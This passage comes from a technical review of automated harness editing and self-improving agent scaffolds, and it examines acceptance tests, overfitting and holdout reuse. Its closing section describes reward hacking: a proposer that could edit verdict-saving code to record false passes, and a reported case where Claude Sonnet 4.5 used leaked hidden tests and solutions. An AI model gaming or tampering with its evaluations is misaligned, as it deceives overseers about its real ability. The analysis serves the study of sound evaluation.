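- Control: the proposer raised the cap from 12 turns to 18. Development results improved, but validation results fell and the cost passed the limit of 110,000 tokens per task, so the test rejected the change.
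- Final checks: the agent could finish only after it had changed some code, the edited files compiled, and a test run had succeeded. The test kept this change.

The result used about a tenth of the rewrite's tokens and less than half of the starting harness's.

The experiment can't show which of the two code-editing methods is more accurate, because their scores differed by only one task. With only 40 tasks, 17 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 58%. The search budgets were also unequal, and each search tried only one candidate for each part it could edit. With more attempts, the prompt rules might have done better, and a rewrite under a token limit might have used as few tokens as the module-by-module harness.

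The gap between one task solved with rules and 16 or 17 solved with code is much harder to attribute to chance. Part of the gap comes from the starting harness, whose worst fault was a history full of old file contents, which an instruction could hardly have fixed.

Shah and Kathrotia then ran the finished harnesses with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon. It solved 4 tasks with the starting harness, 6 with the prompt rules, 12 with the rewrite and 15 with the module-by-module harness. The weaker model in the most cost-effective harness solved four times as many tasks as the stronger model in the starting harness.

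### Why instruction files keep growing

Written rules are still the easiest change to make, and they accumulate. Many code repositories contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions per file more than tripled over the file's lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

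Chakrabarti's explanation is that anyone can add an instruction, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. A maintainer who knows the reason only has to check whether it still applies. Testing is a poor substitute. Suppose two instructions both tell the agent to save its output. Removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both makes the agent fail to save again. To be certain, a maintainer would have to test every combination of instructions, and 39 instructions have $2^{39}$ combinations, about 550 billion.

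If the reasons fade quickly enough, the file never stops growing. Measure an instruction's age $a$ in commits, which are saved changes to the repository. Let $e^{-ba}$ be the chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason at that age, and $s(a)$ the chance that the instruction is surplus. The chance of deletion is then roughly

$$h(a) \approx e^{-ba}\, s(a).$$

Added up over all ages, these chances come to a finite number, so some fraction $S_\infty$ of instructions survives indefinitely. With $A$ additions per commit, the expected number of instructions after $t$ commits grows in a straight line:

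$$\mathbb{E}|D_t| \approx A\, S_\infty\, t.$$

The repository histories fit this form. Chakrabarti estimates that maintainers' memory of the reasons for instructions has a half-life of 3.1 commits, and that they would never individually delete 74.5% of instructions. Older instructions disappear more slowly than newer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if instructions mostly went out of date. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. This is indirect evidence about memory because the half-life is estimated from the pattern of deletions, not from asking maintainers what they remembered.

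Commits that remove at least three quarters of a file account for 67.2% of the instructions lost. The 52 files that Chakrabarti could follow through such a rewrite then started growing again, at 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8% before.

Chakrabarti's remedy, borrowed from ordinary programming, is to give each instruction an explanatory comment that the proposer reads and the agent doesn't. For the sales agent, the comment might be "Added after several runs ended without total.txt. Delete once code enforces this."

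To test the idea, Chakrabarti had models rebuild a prompt from reports of failures, without seeing the underlying requirements. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments had about three times as many instructions as a reference prompt, while prompts with comments had only 1.4% more than the reference. The comments did not make the prompts more effective, as both kinds met 44.0% of the requirements, compared with 85.6% for the reference.

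In a shorter trial, comments from unrelated tasks shortened the prompts at least as much as relevant comments did, but the resulting prompts met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. Apparently any comment encourages a model to delete text, and a relevant one helps it keep the instructions that matter.

The gain on real files was small. Chakrabarti took instruction files from 11 repositories and had a model reconstruct the missing reasons, as comments, from each repository's history. Agents met 42.1% of the applicable requirements with the original file, 44.2% after a model pruned it with these comments, and 37.6% after the model pruned it without them.

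It is less clear how much a long file hurts. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found no significant effect of a file's length on how well agents followed it. It also cites evidence that such files raise token costs by more than 20% without consistently helping agents solve more tasks. Chakrabarti cites conflicting research on both points, which found that models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows and that agents run faster in repositories that have such a file. The effect probably depends on what the file contains, since a correct build command can save an agent several turns, while an unnecessary rule only adds text to every run.

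### When prohibitions beat advice

The wording of a rule seems to matter too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that every rule that helped a coding agent on its own was a prohibition, and every rule that hurt was a positive directive. Shah and Kathrotia attribute this to step-by-step advice making an agent rigid when a task departs from the expected pattern. "Don't edit unrelated files" rules out one mistake and leaves the agent free to find its own solution, whereas "Write a test, then correct the function" is bad advice whenever the fault is in a settings file.

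But the content of a rule may matter less than this suggests. In the same research, random rules improved performance by 13.8 points, as much as expert-chosen rules. A higher score after adding a rule therefore doesn't show that the proposer's diagnosis was right. Comparing the rule with an unrelated one of the same length would be a fairer test.

Prohibitions suit actions that are easy to recognize and almost always wrong, but they can't supply missing knowledge. For example, a rule against guessing the required file name doesn't help an agent that doesn't know the name. A successful harness can also include positive advice, such as *Self-Harness*'s instruction to create the output file early.

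An agent can also break a prohibition, as Shah and Kathrotia's agent did when it finished with empty patches. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* reports that vendors' guides describe instruction files as advice that is not guaranteed to be enforced, and recommend code that runs automatically for firm limits. A rule belongs in code when a program can recognize the forbidden action, but text is still needed for rules that require judgment, such as a ban on condescending replies.

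### Which models benefit

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, by Lin and colleagues, found little difference between proposers and also compared the models that solve the tasks. The table gives each model's pass rate with the starting harness and, in brackets, the largest gain in points from any of three proposers. MCP-Atlas tests the use of real software tools.

| Task-solving model | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas | SWE-bench Verified |
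|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% (+5.8) | 3.6% (+1.0) | 3.6% (+4.4) |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.7% (+1.1) | 25.0% (+4.3) | 20.7% (+19.3) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% (+7.0) | 28.0% (+7.0) | 26.2% (+15.8) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8% (+15.1) | 42.4% (+3.6) | 66.0% (+2.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.4% (+3.5) | 54.0% (+3.2) | 73.2% (+2.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.6% (+5.8) | 61.0% (+3.6) | 74.2% (+2.6) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-ability models benefit most, because strong models already solve many tasks and weak ones fail to use the help. The SWE-bench results fit this pattern well, but the SkillsBench results fit it only loosely, because the weakest and strongest models there gained the same amount. Reporting the best of three results also inflates the gains, since the best result is often partly due to luck.

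There is more direct evidence that weak models use skills poorly. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. In one run it identified the right skill but put the request for it inside a larger command, so the harness never supplied the text. When a skill did load, Qwen3-32B followed it only 14% of the time, according to a judge model, compared with 76% for Opus. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them in only 35% of those runs.

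Weak models also follow a skill less closely as a run goes on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

All the edits in these experiments were guidance. Trace-to-Architecture's edits included checks in code, and in its experiments the smallest model gained the most. A model that forgets a written procedure by the end of a run may still benefit from a check that runs every time.

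### New ability or better use of an old one

A higher pass rate can mean that the agent now solves tasks it never solved before, or that it more often solves tasks it could already solve some of the time. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first expansion and the second elicitation. They separate the two by running each harness many times on the same tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c_i$ of $n$ runs on task $i$, the share of $N$ tasks that it would solve at least once in $k$ attempts is

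$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \binom{n-c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Suppose a new harness raises the chance of solving a task on a single attempt from 10% to 90%. Given 64 attempts, both the old and new harness would almost certainly succeed at least once. Elicitation therefore raises pass@1 but barely affects pass@64, while expansion raises both.

Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness to write new harnesses. On LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges in a case, GPT-OSS-20B gained 25 points on a single attempt. Most of this gain came from eliciting abilities the model already had, since over 64 attempts it improved only from 53 of 100 tasks to 56, solving seven new tasks and losing four old ones. With the new harness, it beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in the starting harness by 16 points at one attempt but trailed it by four at 64.

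An agent that can look things up has more room for expansion. One question in HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several articles, was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs. The new harness searched for Litto's name, which it had just discovered, and found the article in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122.

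Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether it belongs to the model or to the whole agent. The agent went from never answering the question to almost always answering it, but the model could presumably have used the article all along, so its own skills didn't change.

Hard tasks benefited less. On hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% at least once in 128 attempts with the original harness and at most 73.2% with the new ones. The larger Qwen3-32B reached 78.0% with the original harness. When Kim and colleagues gave hard questions more weight in the search, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share solved at least once stayed at 73.2%. On hard AppWorld tasks, the new harnesses raised that share from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%.

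A model that fails a task in 128 attempts may still be able to do it, and some correct answers may be lucky guesses. For someone who needs one correct answer, eliciting an ability the model already has is as useful as adding a new one. The difference matters more to a system that learns from its successes, because its first success on a new kind of task gives it an example it didn't have before.

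The selected harness also contained hidden assumptions that did not hold on new tasks. On three other classification datasets, the share of tasks it solved in 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the original's. One of its rules allowed several labels per answer when a dataset had many short labels, which suited LawBench. The rule also applied to a set of banking questions that each required exactly one label, and some answers failed because they contained two.

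### Changing the improver

All the edits so far left the proposer's own procedure as it was. A system can also edit that procedure. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, did this with an "improver", a program $I$ that takes a scoring function $u$, a solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns what should be a better solution:

$$s' = I(u, s, L).$$

Their first improver asked the model for several candidate solutions and returned the one with the best score. Since an improver is itself a program, it can serve as the solution to improve. It only needs a score, which is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks $D$:

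$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big).$$

Each round then applies the current improver to its own code: $I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$.

The main test task was a puzzle about strings of bits. Each string's label depends on whether a hidden set of positions contains an odd or even number of ones, and some of the example labels are wrong. With GPT-4, average results on new puzzles improved over one to three rounds. Results declined with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so a model that writes poor improvers can make the procedure worse.

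Zelikman and colleagues also tested a successful improver from the fourth round on five other problems, and it beat the first improver on all of them. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on an assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. These results show that the improver got better at improving ordinary programs, but Zelikman and colleagues note that such an improver need not be better at improving itself.

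The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only part of its improvement procedure, because the step that diagnoses failures stays fixed. It relies on better coding also making the agent better at editing itself, a benefit that learning to write better poetry would not bring.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore puts the task-solving agent and the improver in one program that can rewrite any part of itself. The archive and the rule for choosing parents still come from the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the system can't change them in the main experiments. The tasks included predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

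| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improver kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with hand-written changes for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The editable improver clearly beat the fixed one. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance, and on coding tasks the two systems made similar progress. The paper review scores also exaggerate the gain, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format and some of the improvement came from learning the right format.

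The improver wrote code to track scores across generations and gave itself a memory for explanations and plans. In one memory entry, it noted that generation 55 reviewed papers most accurately but rejected too many, that generation 64 was more balanced, and that a later version should combine the two.

### Evidence that improving has improved

A rising task score doesn't show that the improver has got better, because an unchanged improver can also keep raising the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 19 points on SWE-bench while its editor stayed the same. A better test is to run the old and new improvers on tasks neither has seen, with the same starting agent, model and budget, and compare the results.

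Zhang and colleagues' measure, imp@k, does this. The improver $M$ stays fixed while it generates up to $k$ new agents, starting from agent $A$. If $A_k^*$ is the one with the best validation score and $u$ is the test score, then

$$\text{imp@}k(M) = u(A_k^*) - u(A).$$

In one experiment, systems that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards had to improve an agent for the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With $k = 50$, the original improver gained 0.0 and the evolved system gained 0.630. Transferring only the evolved improver gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so most of the gain evidently came from the improver.

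Here too, the starting agent scored zero because of its output format. Reliably noticing such errors would account for much of an improver's measured gain, so a fairer test would start from an agent that already works. Starting from ProofAutoGrader, an existing grading program, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601, a real but much smaller gain.

The transferred systems' early advantage also shrank with a longer search. After 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing itself, they reached 0.640 and systems that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The evolved improver seems to find good agents sooner, but it didn't clearly find better ones by the end.

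Showing acceleration would require comparing several generations of improvers. If one improver writes a second, and the second writes a third, the third would have to improve on the second by more than the second improved on the first, using the same amount of compute. Neither *STOP* nor *Hyperagents* shows this. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and Zelikman and colleagues say that *STOP* is not full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changes.

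### Changing the weights

Harness editing resembles reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. *HarnessX* (2026) treats the harness as the state, each edit as an action, and trajectories and scores as the feedback. It uses this comparison to predict three problems and confirms them in experiments: edits that exploit the scoring, edits that undo earlier gains, and searches that try too few kinds of edit. In its system, AEGIS, a model summarizes the evidence, then plans, writes and criticizes an edit, which fixed code accepts or rejects.

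*Harness-R1* goes further by training the proposer's weights while keeping the task-solving model fixed. The proposer, a model with 9 billion parameters, reads a batch of failures and writes eight alternative patches. The system installs each patch in turn and reruns the task-solving agent on the whole batch. Each patch's reward is the average change in the agent's score, and training makes the proposer more likely to write patches like those that earned higher rewards.

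Across three benchmarks, the trained proposer's patches raised a Qwen3.5-9B agent's average success rate from 44.3% to 53.6%. Training the agent's own weights raised it to 59.2%, and patches from a proposer trained for that agent then raised it to 64.2%, so the gains from the two kinds of change can add up. But the reward comes from the same tasks whose failures the proposer has just read, so patches that repair those tasks are rewarded whether or not they would help with later ones.

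Shah and Kathrotia point out that new weights can also leave an existing harness full of checks for mistakes the model no longer makes, because the model now fails in different ways.

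## Deciding which revisions to keep

Under most acceptance tests, a system keeps a change if it raises the score. But once the system has used a score to choose a version, that score is no longer a fair estimate of how good the version is.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a system tests $K$ candidate harnesses and keeps the one with the best result. Write candidate $k$'s measured score as

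$$X_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is its true average over all tasks of the relevant kind and $\varepsilon_k$ is the error. Part of the error is luck in the runs, and the rest comes from quirks of the tasks in the pool. Even if the errors average zero across all candidates, they don't average zero for winners, because a candidate with a positive error is more likely to win. The winner's score is therefore too high on average. This is the "optimizer's curse", a term that *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler.

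Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, give an upper limit for the part due to luck. If $s$ measures the spread of the errors and $k^*$ is the winner, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{k^*} - \mu_{k^*}] \le s\sqrt{2 \ln K}.$$

On one set of travel-planning tasks, scored from 0 to 1, the average score from a single run through 48 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.023. Choosing the best candidate from single runs could therefore inflate the winner's score by up to 0.05 with 10 candidates or 0.06 with 30. Averaging four runs per candidate halves these limits.

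The bias depends on measurement errors affecting which candidate is chosen. If one candidate is far better than the others, it wins despite these errors, and its score is nearly unbiased. The bias is largest when many candidates are about equally good, which is common late in a search.

It also assumes that results contain errors, which is hard to dispute. Tian and colleagues scored the plans with a program that added no randomness, but the same configuration's score still drifted by up to 0.05 between nights. Rerunning the winning revision on the same tasks gives a new reading without the old luck, but the effect of those tasks' quirks remains until the system tries other tasks.

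Results from actual searches fit this conclusion. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which had models optimize harnesses, the final test score was below the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs. If the validation and test tasks were equally hard and there were no bias, we would expect this in about half of the runs. But the test tasks may have been harder, so the paper claims only that the best validation score is optimistic.

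A score can be inflated even if the system hasn't become worse. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes the more serious case, Goodhart's law, in which the measured reward keeps rising but true performance eventually falls.

### How often a useless edit passes

*Self-Harness* accepts an edit if the number of passes rises in one pool and falls in neither.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhang and colleagues gave each harness 86 development attempts and 42 validation attempts. With MiniMax M2.5, the starting harness passed 37 and 17 of them, or 43.0% and 40.5%. If an edit does nothing, the counts before and after it are two draws from the same distribution. Let $t_d$ and $t_v$ be the chances that the two counts tie on the development and validation tasks. By symmetry, the chance that a count doesn't fall is $(1+t)/2$. The edit passes if neither count falls, unless both tie:

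$$P = \frac{1+t_d}{2} \cdot \frac{1+t_v}{2} - t_d t_v.$$

With these pass rates, $t_d \approx 0.061$ and $t_v \approx 0.089$, so

$$P \approx 0.531 \times 0.545 - 0.005 \approx 0.28.$$

On average, a search that tested ten useless edits would keep almost three.

The calculation treats all attempts as independent and equally likely to pass within each pool. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and each one gets two attempts. If the agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, the counts vary less and tie more often, which raises the chance to around 30%. The system also compares every candidate in a round with the same measurement of the old harness, so one unlucky measurement can let through several useless edits.

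More attempts would barely help with this problem. With ten times as many, a useless edit would still pass about 26% of the time, because the rule depends only on the direction of the change, and chance moves a score up about as often as down. To keep out useless edits, the rule must also require a minimum gain.

The same method gives the chances for edits that do have an effect, assuming that it is the same size in both pools.

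| True effect on the pass rate | Chance that the edit passes |
|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 10% |
| None | 28% |
| 5 points higher | 55% |
| 10 points higher | 78% |

So the rule does favour good edits, but it also rejects nearly half of those worth five points.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effects of a looser rule over many rounds. A proposer repeatedly edited the prompt of a small model that solved school mathematics problems, and the system kept any edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems each time. No large improvement was available, but the system still kept 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 separate problems, 72% to 100% of these edits brought no gain. The smallest of the three models tested lost 4.9 points over the run, while the largest lost nothing.

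### Why validation tasks wear out

Even if the proposer never sees the validation tasks, information about them gets into the harness, because the tasks help determine which edits are kept and later edits build on those.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why reusing a holdout set, data kept back for checking, is a problem. The set gives a fair estimate because the analyst chose what to check without using that data. That condition no longer holds once an answer from the set has influenced the next choice.

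Even a very large holdout set can give a misleading score if the analyst has already used it to choose the classifier's attributes. In one experiment, a simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on new data.

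A pool becomes unreliable faster when each evaluation reveals more about it. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a fresh pool would give the wrong result for a given edit. If everything the system has learned from the pool fits into $k$ bits, that chance rises to at most $2^k\beta$. A decision to accept or reject reveals at most one bit, whereas an exact score can reveal several. Telling the proposer only whether an edit passed is therefore safer, though even ten such decisions could in the worst case multiply the risk by 1,024.

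Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, limits what an analyst can learn from the holdout data. It compares the results on the training and holdout data. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the false discovery.

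Thresholdout's full guarantee would be hard to get in agent experiments because it requires so many tasks. One condition in the proof alone requires about 1,900 tasks to keep errors below five points with 95% confidence, and the full guarantee requires far more. *Self-Harness* had 21 validation tasks on Terminal-Bench. Thresholdout still worked in Dwork and colleagues' experiment, which used looser settings than the proof requires, so it might also help with a smaller pool of tasks, but without the guarantee.

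### The same computation spent on more attempts

A search that tries five versions of a harness on every task gets five chances to solve each task. Five attempts with the original harness might have solved just as many. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang et al.) compares the two methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving each five attempts per task. The table gives average results for three models.

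| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness, revised for all tasks together | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the model chose among its independent attempts, and the other methods used their last attempt. With tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. Revising one harness for all tasks did worse than trying again, both with and without tests. The best harness from that search passed 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt, only two points more than the original, so most of its apparent gain came from having several tries.

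This comparison is a little unfair to harness editing, because the agent normally can't run the verifier on a real task and submit whichever attempt passes. A good harness also remains useful after the search ends. Revising it here took 445 runs, not counting the analysis, while making five attempts instead of one adds four runs to every later task. A harness that brought the same benefit would therefore take fewer runs overall after about 110 tasks. But the benefit has to carry over to those tasks, and these harnesses had no average gain on the separate test pool.

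Extra attempts also can't fix a fault that affects every attempt. Shah and Kathrotia's starting harness, for example, solved no more tasks in three attempts than in one. In other cases, extra attempts cancel the advantage of a new harness. Kim and colleagues found that a new harness put GPT-OSS-20B ahead of the larger GPT-OSS-120B on LawBench, but that the larger model led at 11 attempts.

In long games, editing the harness worked better than refining play under a fixed harness. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games and is scored on how efficiently it plays compared with people. With the same number of actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 with harness editing during play and 43.3 with a fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 38.2 and 21.1. The agents wrote tools for themselves, including one that compares successive screens. On five simulation games with a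 12-hour limit, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the games gave the agents more room to improve and much more detailed feedback. Each harness was used only in the game it was developed in, so the results show that editing a harness can help an agent adapt to one long task, but not that the edits would help in another game.

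### Gains that vanish on other benchmarks

A separate test pool exposes gains that came from luck, but it can miss gains that depend on quirks shared by the whole benchmark. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with four earlier ones, all starting from the same harness. Each method revised the harness using 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. The researchers then tested the revised harnesses on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

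| Method | Legal tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| Test-Time Harness Evolution | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five methods gained about two points on the other legal tasks, so they would all have passed an ordinary test pool. On the three other benchmarks, the four earlier methods gained at most 0.9 points, and two of them scored lower than the starting harness.

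The instructions added to the harnesses may explain why. Meta-Harness added a compulsory 730-word procedure that told the agent each item would be graded against a strict rubric. Test-Time Harness Evolution added about 8,500 words of instructions, roughly 1,000 of which applied only to marked-up documents. Neither harness named a particular task, so a search for copied task names would have found nothing.

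RRSI leaves the proposer free to edit any part of the harness but limits how it searches and what it may keep.

- Edit budget: early candidates may combine three or four edits, but the last ones may contain only one. This makes it easier to tell which edit caused a gain.
- Screening: before a test, a model reads the changed code and rejects anything written for specific tasks.
- Noise allowance: the system first reruns the unchanged harness to find out how much its score varies. On Terminal-Bench, this came to three passes in 178 attempts. A candidate can't fall below the best score so far by more than this amount, and a gain within it doesn't justify a substantial increase in cost.
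- Cost rule: on coding tasks, a candidate with a clear gain may use 10% more tokens, plus 25% for each additional pass. One early candidate gained seven passes, so it could use up to 185% more. It used 130% more, and the system kept it.
- Removal: if recent edits to a component haven't brought any gain, the proposer receives it as something to delete.

The legal search kept four of 32 candidate edits. Three of the four added code that reads the agent's finished files and reports specific gaps, such as a source value missing from them. Checks like these make sense for many kinds of documents.

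When Xia and colleagues then removed all the limits, the score on the search tasks rose to 92.8, but the average on the other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 40.3, and token use rose by more than half. That average was 41.0 when they removed only the limits on acceptance and 41.9 when they removed only the limits on proposals, so both kinds seem to matter. It is less clear which individual limits matter. The screening model rejected only one of 38 candidates in the coding search, and only because the proposer had named the wrong component.

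A second search with the full method averaged 43.7 on the other benchmarks, almost the same as the first, but the researchers didn't report repeating the search with the reduced versions. Models judged the results on these benchmarks, so the scores could partly reflect writing style. The method also gained 4.3 points on unseen engineering tasks that simulators scored, so style can't account for all of its success.

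### Remedies compared

| Remedy | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | Lucky results and edits that fit particular tasks | New tasks from the same benchmark share its quirks |
| Repeated runs | Lucky results | The edit may still suit only these tasks |
| Size limits on edits | Useless changes bundled with useful ones | Some changes work only in combination |
| Proof that new code runs | Gains that the edit can't have caused | The code may run without helping |
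| Human approval | Rules that suit only the test | A reader can't see luck in a score |
| Rollback | Harm that appears later | The evidence for undoing an edit is noisy too |

Fresh tasks are the most direct remedy, but each is fully fresh only the first time it is used. A system can save them for edits that have already passed a test that uses fewer resources. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested edits to itself overnight, with at least 64 tasks for each version in later comparisons. One night, an edit seemed to help, though never by more than two standard errors. When a test on reserved tasks did not confirm the improvement, the agent withdrew the edit.

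Repeated runs help most when the system compares the two versions task by task. An edit that fixes six tasks and breaks five raises the total by one, which doesn't reveal the losses. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia et al., 2026) counts both fixes and losses. Under a simple version of its test, eight fixes and no losses are convincing, but five fixes and three losses aren't, because eight fair coin flips produce at least five heads 36% of the time. With one model on a mathematics benchmark, edits accepted under the ordinary rule broke 36.5% of the tasks the agent already solved, while edits accepted under the new rule broke none. Luck probably explains some of those losses.

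*PACE* uses a betting scheme that lets the system stop testing an edit as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The stake starts at 1, grows by half for each task that only the new version solves, and falls by half for each task that only the old version solves. The system accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight fixes. A useless edit has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however often the system checks the stake.

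That limit applies to each edit separately, so 100 useless edits could still lead to five false acceptances on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) spreads one error allowance over an unlimited series of edits by giving each successive edit a smaller share, so later edits need stronger evidence. The paper doesn't prove that its combination of methods is safe when the proposer can exploit weaknesses in the test. ZayxShawn also tried a correction across rounds, but at a strict setting the correction rejected the one real improvement.

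A limit on size makes an edit easier to judge, but even a one-sentence edit can describe a benchmark's grading rubric. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a related method, SkillEvoReg, which hides random parts of the agent's written procedure while the system revises it, to keep the revision from depending on one particular combination of instructions.

The easiest check is whether the edit had any effect. *Self-Harness* rejects proposals that change no editable part or crash before producing a valid result. In Trace-to-Architecture, the proposer also specifies what evidence would show that the edit took effect. Such evidence is harder to get when the edit is an instruction, because a log can show that the model received the instruction but not that the instruction influenced it.

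Human reviewers are better placed to judge whether a rule makes sense outside the test. A lawyer might have noticed that Meta-Harness's compulsory procedure described a grading scheme. Having document owners approve edits, as at the supercomputing centre, also makes someone responsible for the content. But reviewers can be persuaded by a plausible explanation to accept an edit whose gain was due to luck.

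Rollback limits the damage from a mistake if the system can undo one edit without disturbing later ones. Tian and colleagues required the proposer to state in advance which results should count against each edit. This is better than deciding afterwards, when the proposer can find an excuse for almost any bad result.

### When a noisy filter is good enough

A lenient rule can still improve the agent. Suppose a proposer writes ten edits, of which two raise the pass rate by five points, two lower it by five points and six do nothing. At the acceptance rates calculated for *Self-Harness*, the system would keep on average 1.1 useful edits, 0.2 harmful ones and 1.7 that do nothing. If the effects are additive, the agent would gain about 4.5 points, even though most of the accepted edits don't help. With effects of this size, the system improves on average as long as the proposer writes at least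 one useful edit for every five or six harmful ones.

Tian and colleagues' rule allowed the average score to drop by up to 0.02, and 18 of 26 candidates for the smaller of their two main models passed. Even so, on 72 travel tasks that the search never used, that model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.30, and the larger model's rose from 0.32 to 0.44. After each accepted edit, the system scored the new harness again with four fresh runs, so a lucky score didn't become the standard for the next round.

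A lenient rule can beat a strict one when the gains are modest. ZayxShawn planted a mildly harmful instruction in a prompt, so that removing it would bring a real improvement. The lenient rule, which kept any revision with a higher score, gained 18 points, while the strict rule, a betting scheme, gained 14. With a more harmful instruction and a larger model, the strict rule was more reliable, gaining 74 points with little variation between runs, while the lenient rule averaged 54 and varied widely. With only five runs each, the difference in averages could be due to chance.

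A lenient rule for accepting edits makes most sense early in a search, when the harness has obvious faults and many edits bring large gains. Later, the remaining gains are smaller and a larger share of the accepted edits is useless, so the same rule may do more harm than good. Leniency also makes more sense for an edit that is easy to undo than for one that lets an agent delete a customer's records without asking.

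## When the system can alter its own evidence

An acceptance test, strict or lenient, works only if the results it receives are real. Suppose the sales agent's proposer can edit the agent's instructions and tools, and also the code that saves verdicts. It can then raise the recorded pass rate without making the agent any better at adding up sales.

A recorded score can exceed an agent's real ability because of overfitting, a weak test or tampering, and the remedies differ.

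| Problem | Example with the sales agent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | A new rule fits the date formats in the development folders and no others | Test on new tasks |
| Exploiting a weak test | The verifier checks only that total.txt exists, so the agent writes a guess | Strengthen the test |
| Tampering | An edit makes the harness record a pass whatever the verifier returned | Keep the verifier and the records out of the system's reach |

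New tasks can expose overfitting, but a harness that always records a pass will record a pass on those too. A better verifier doesn't help either if the harness doesn't use its result.

An agent can exploit a weak test without touching the scoring. Roesner and Kohno (2026) noticed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that Hyperagents, the system that can rewrite its own improver, accidentally gave the agent access to hidden tests and sample solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes used them. The tests still ran correctly, and the stored scores matched the results. Hyperagents' developers confirmed the fault and the proposed fix.

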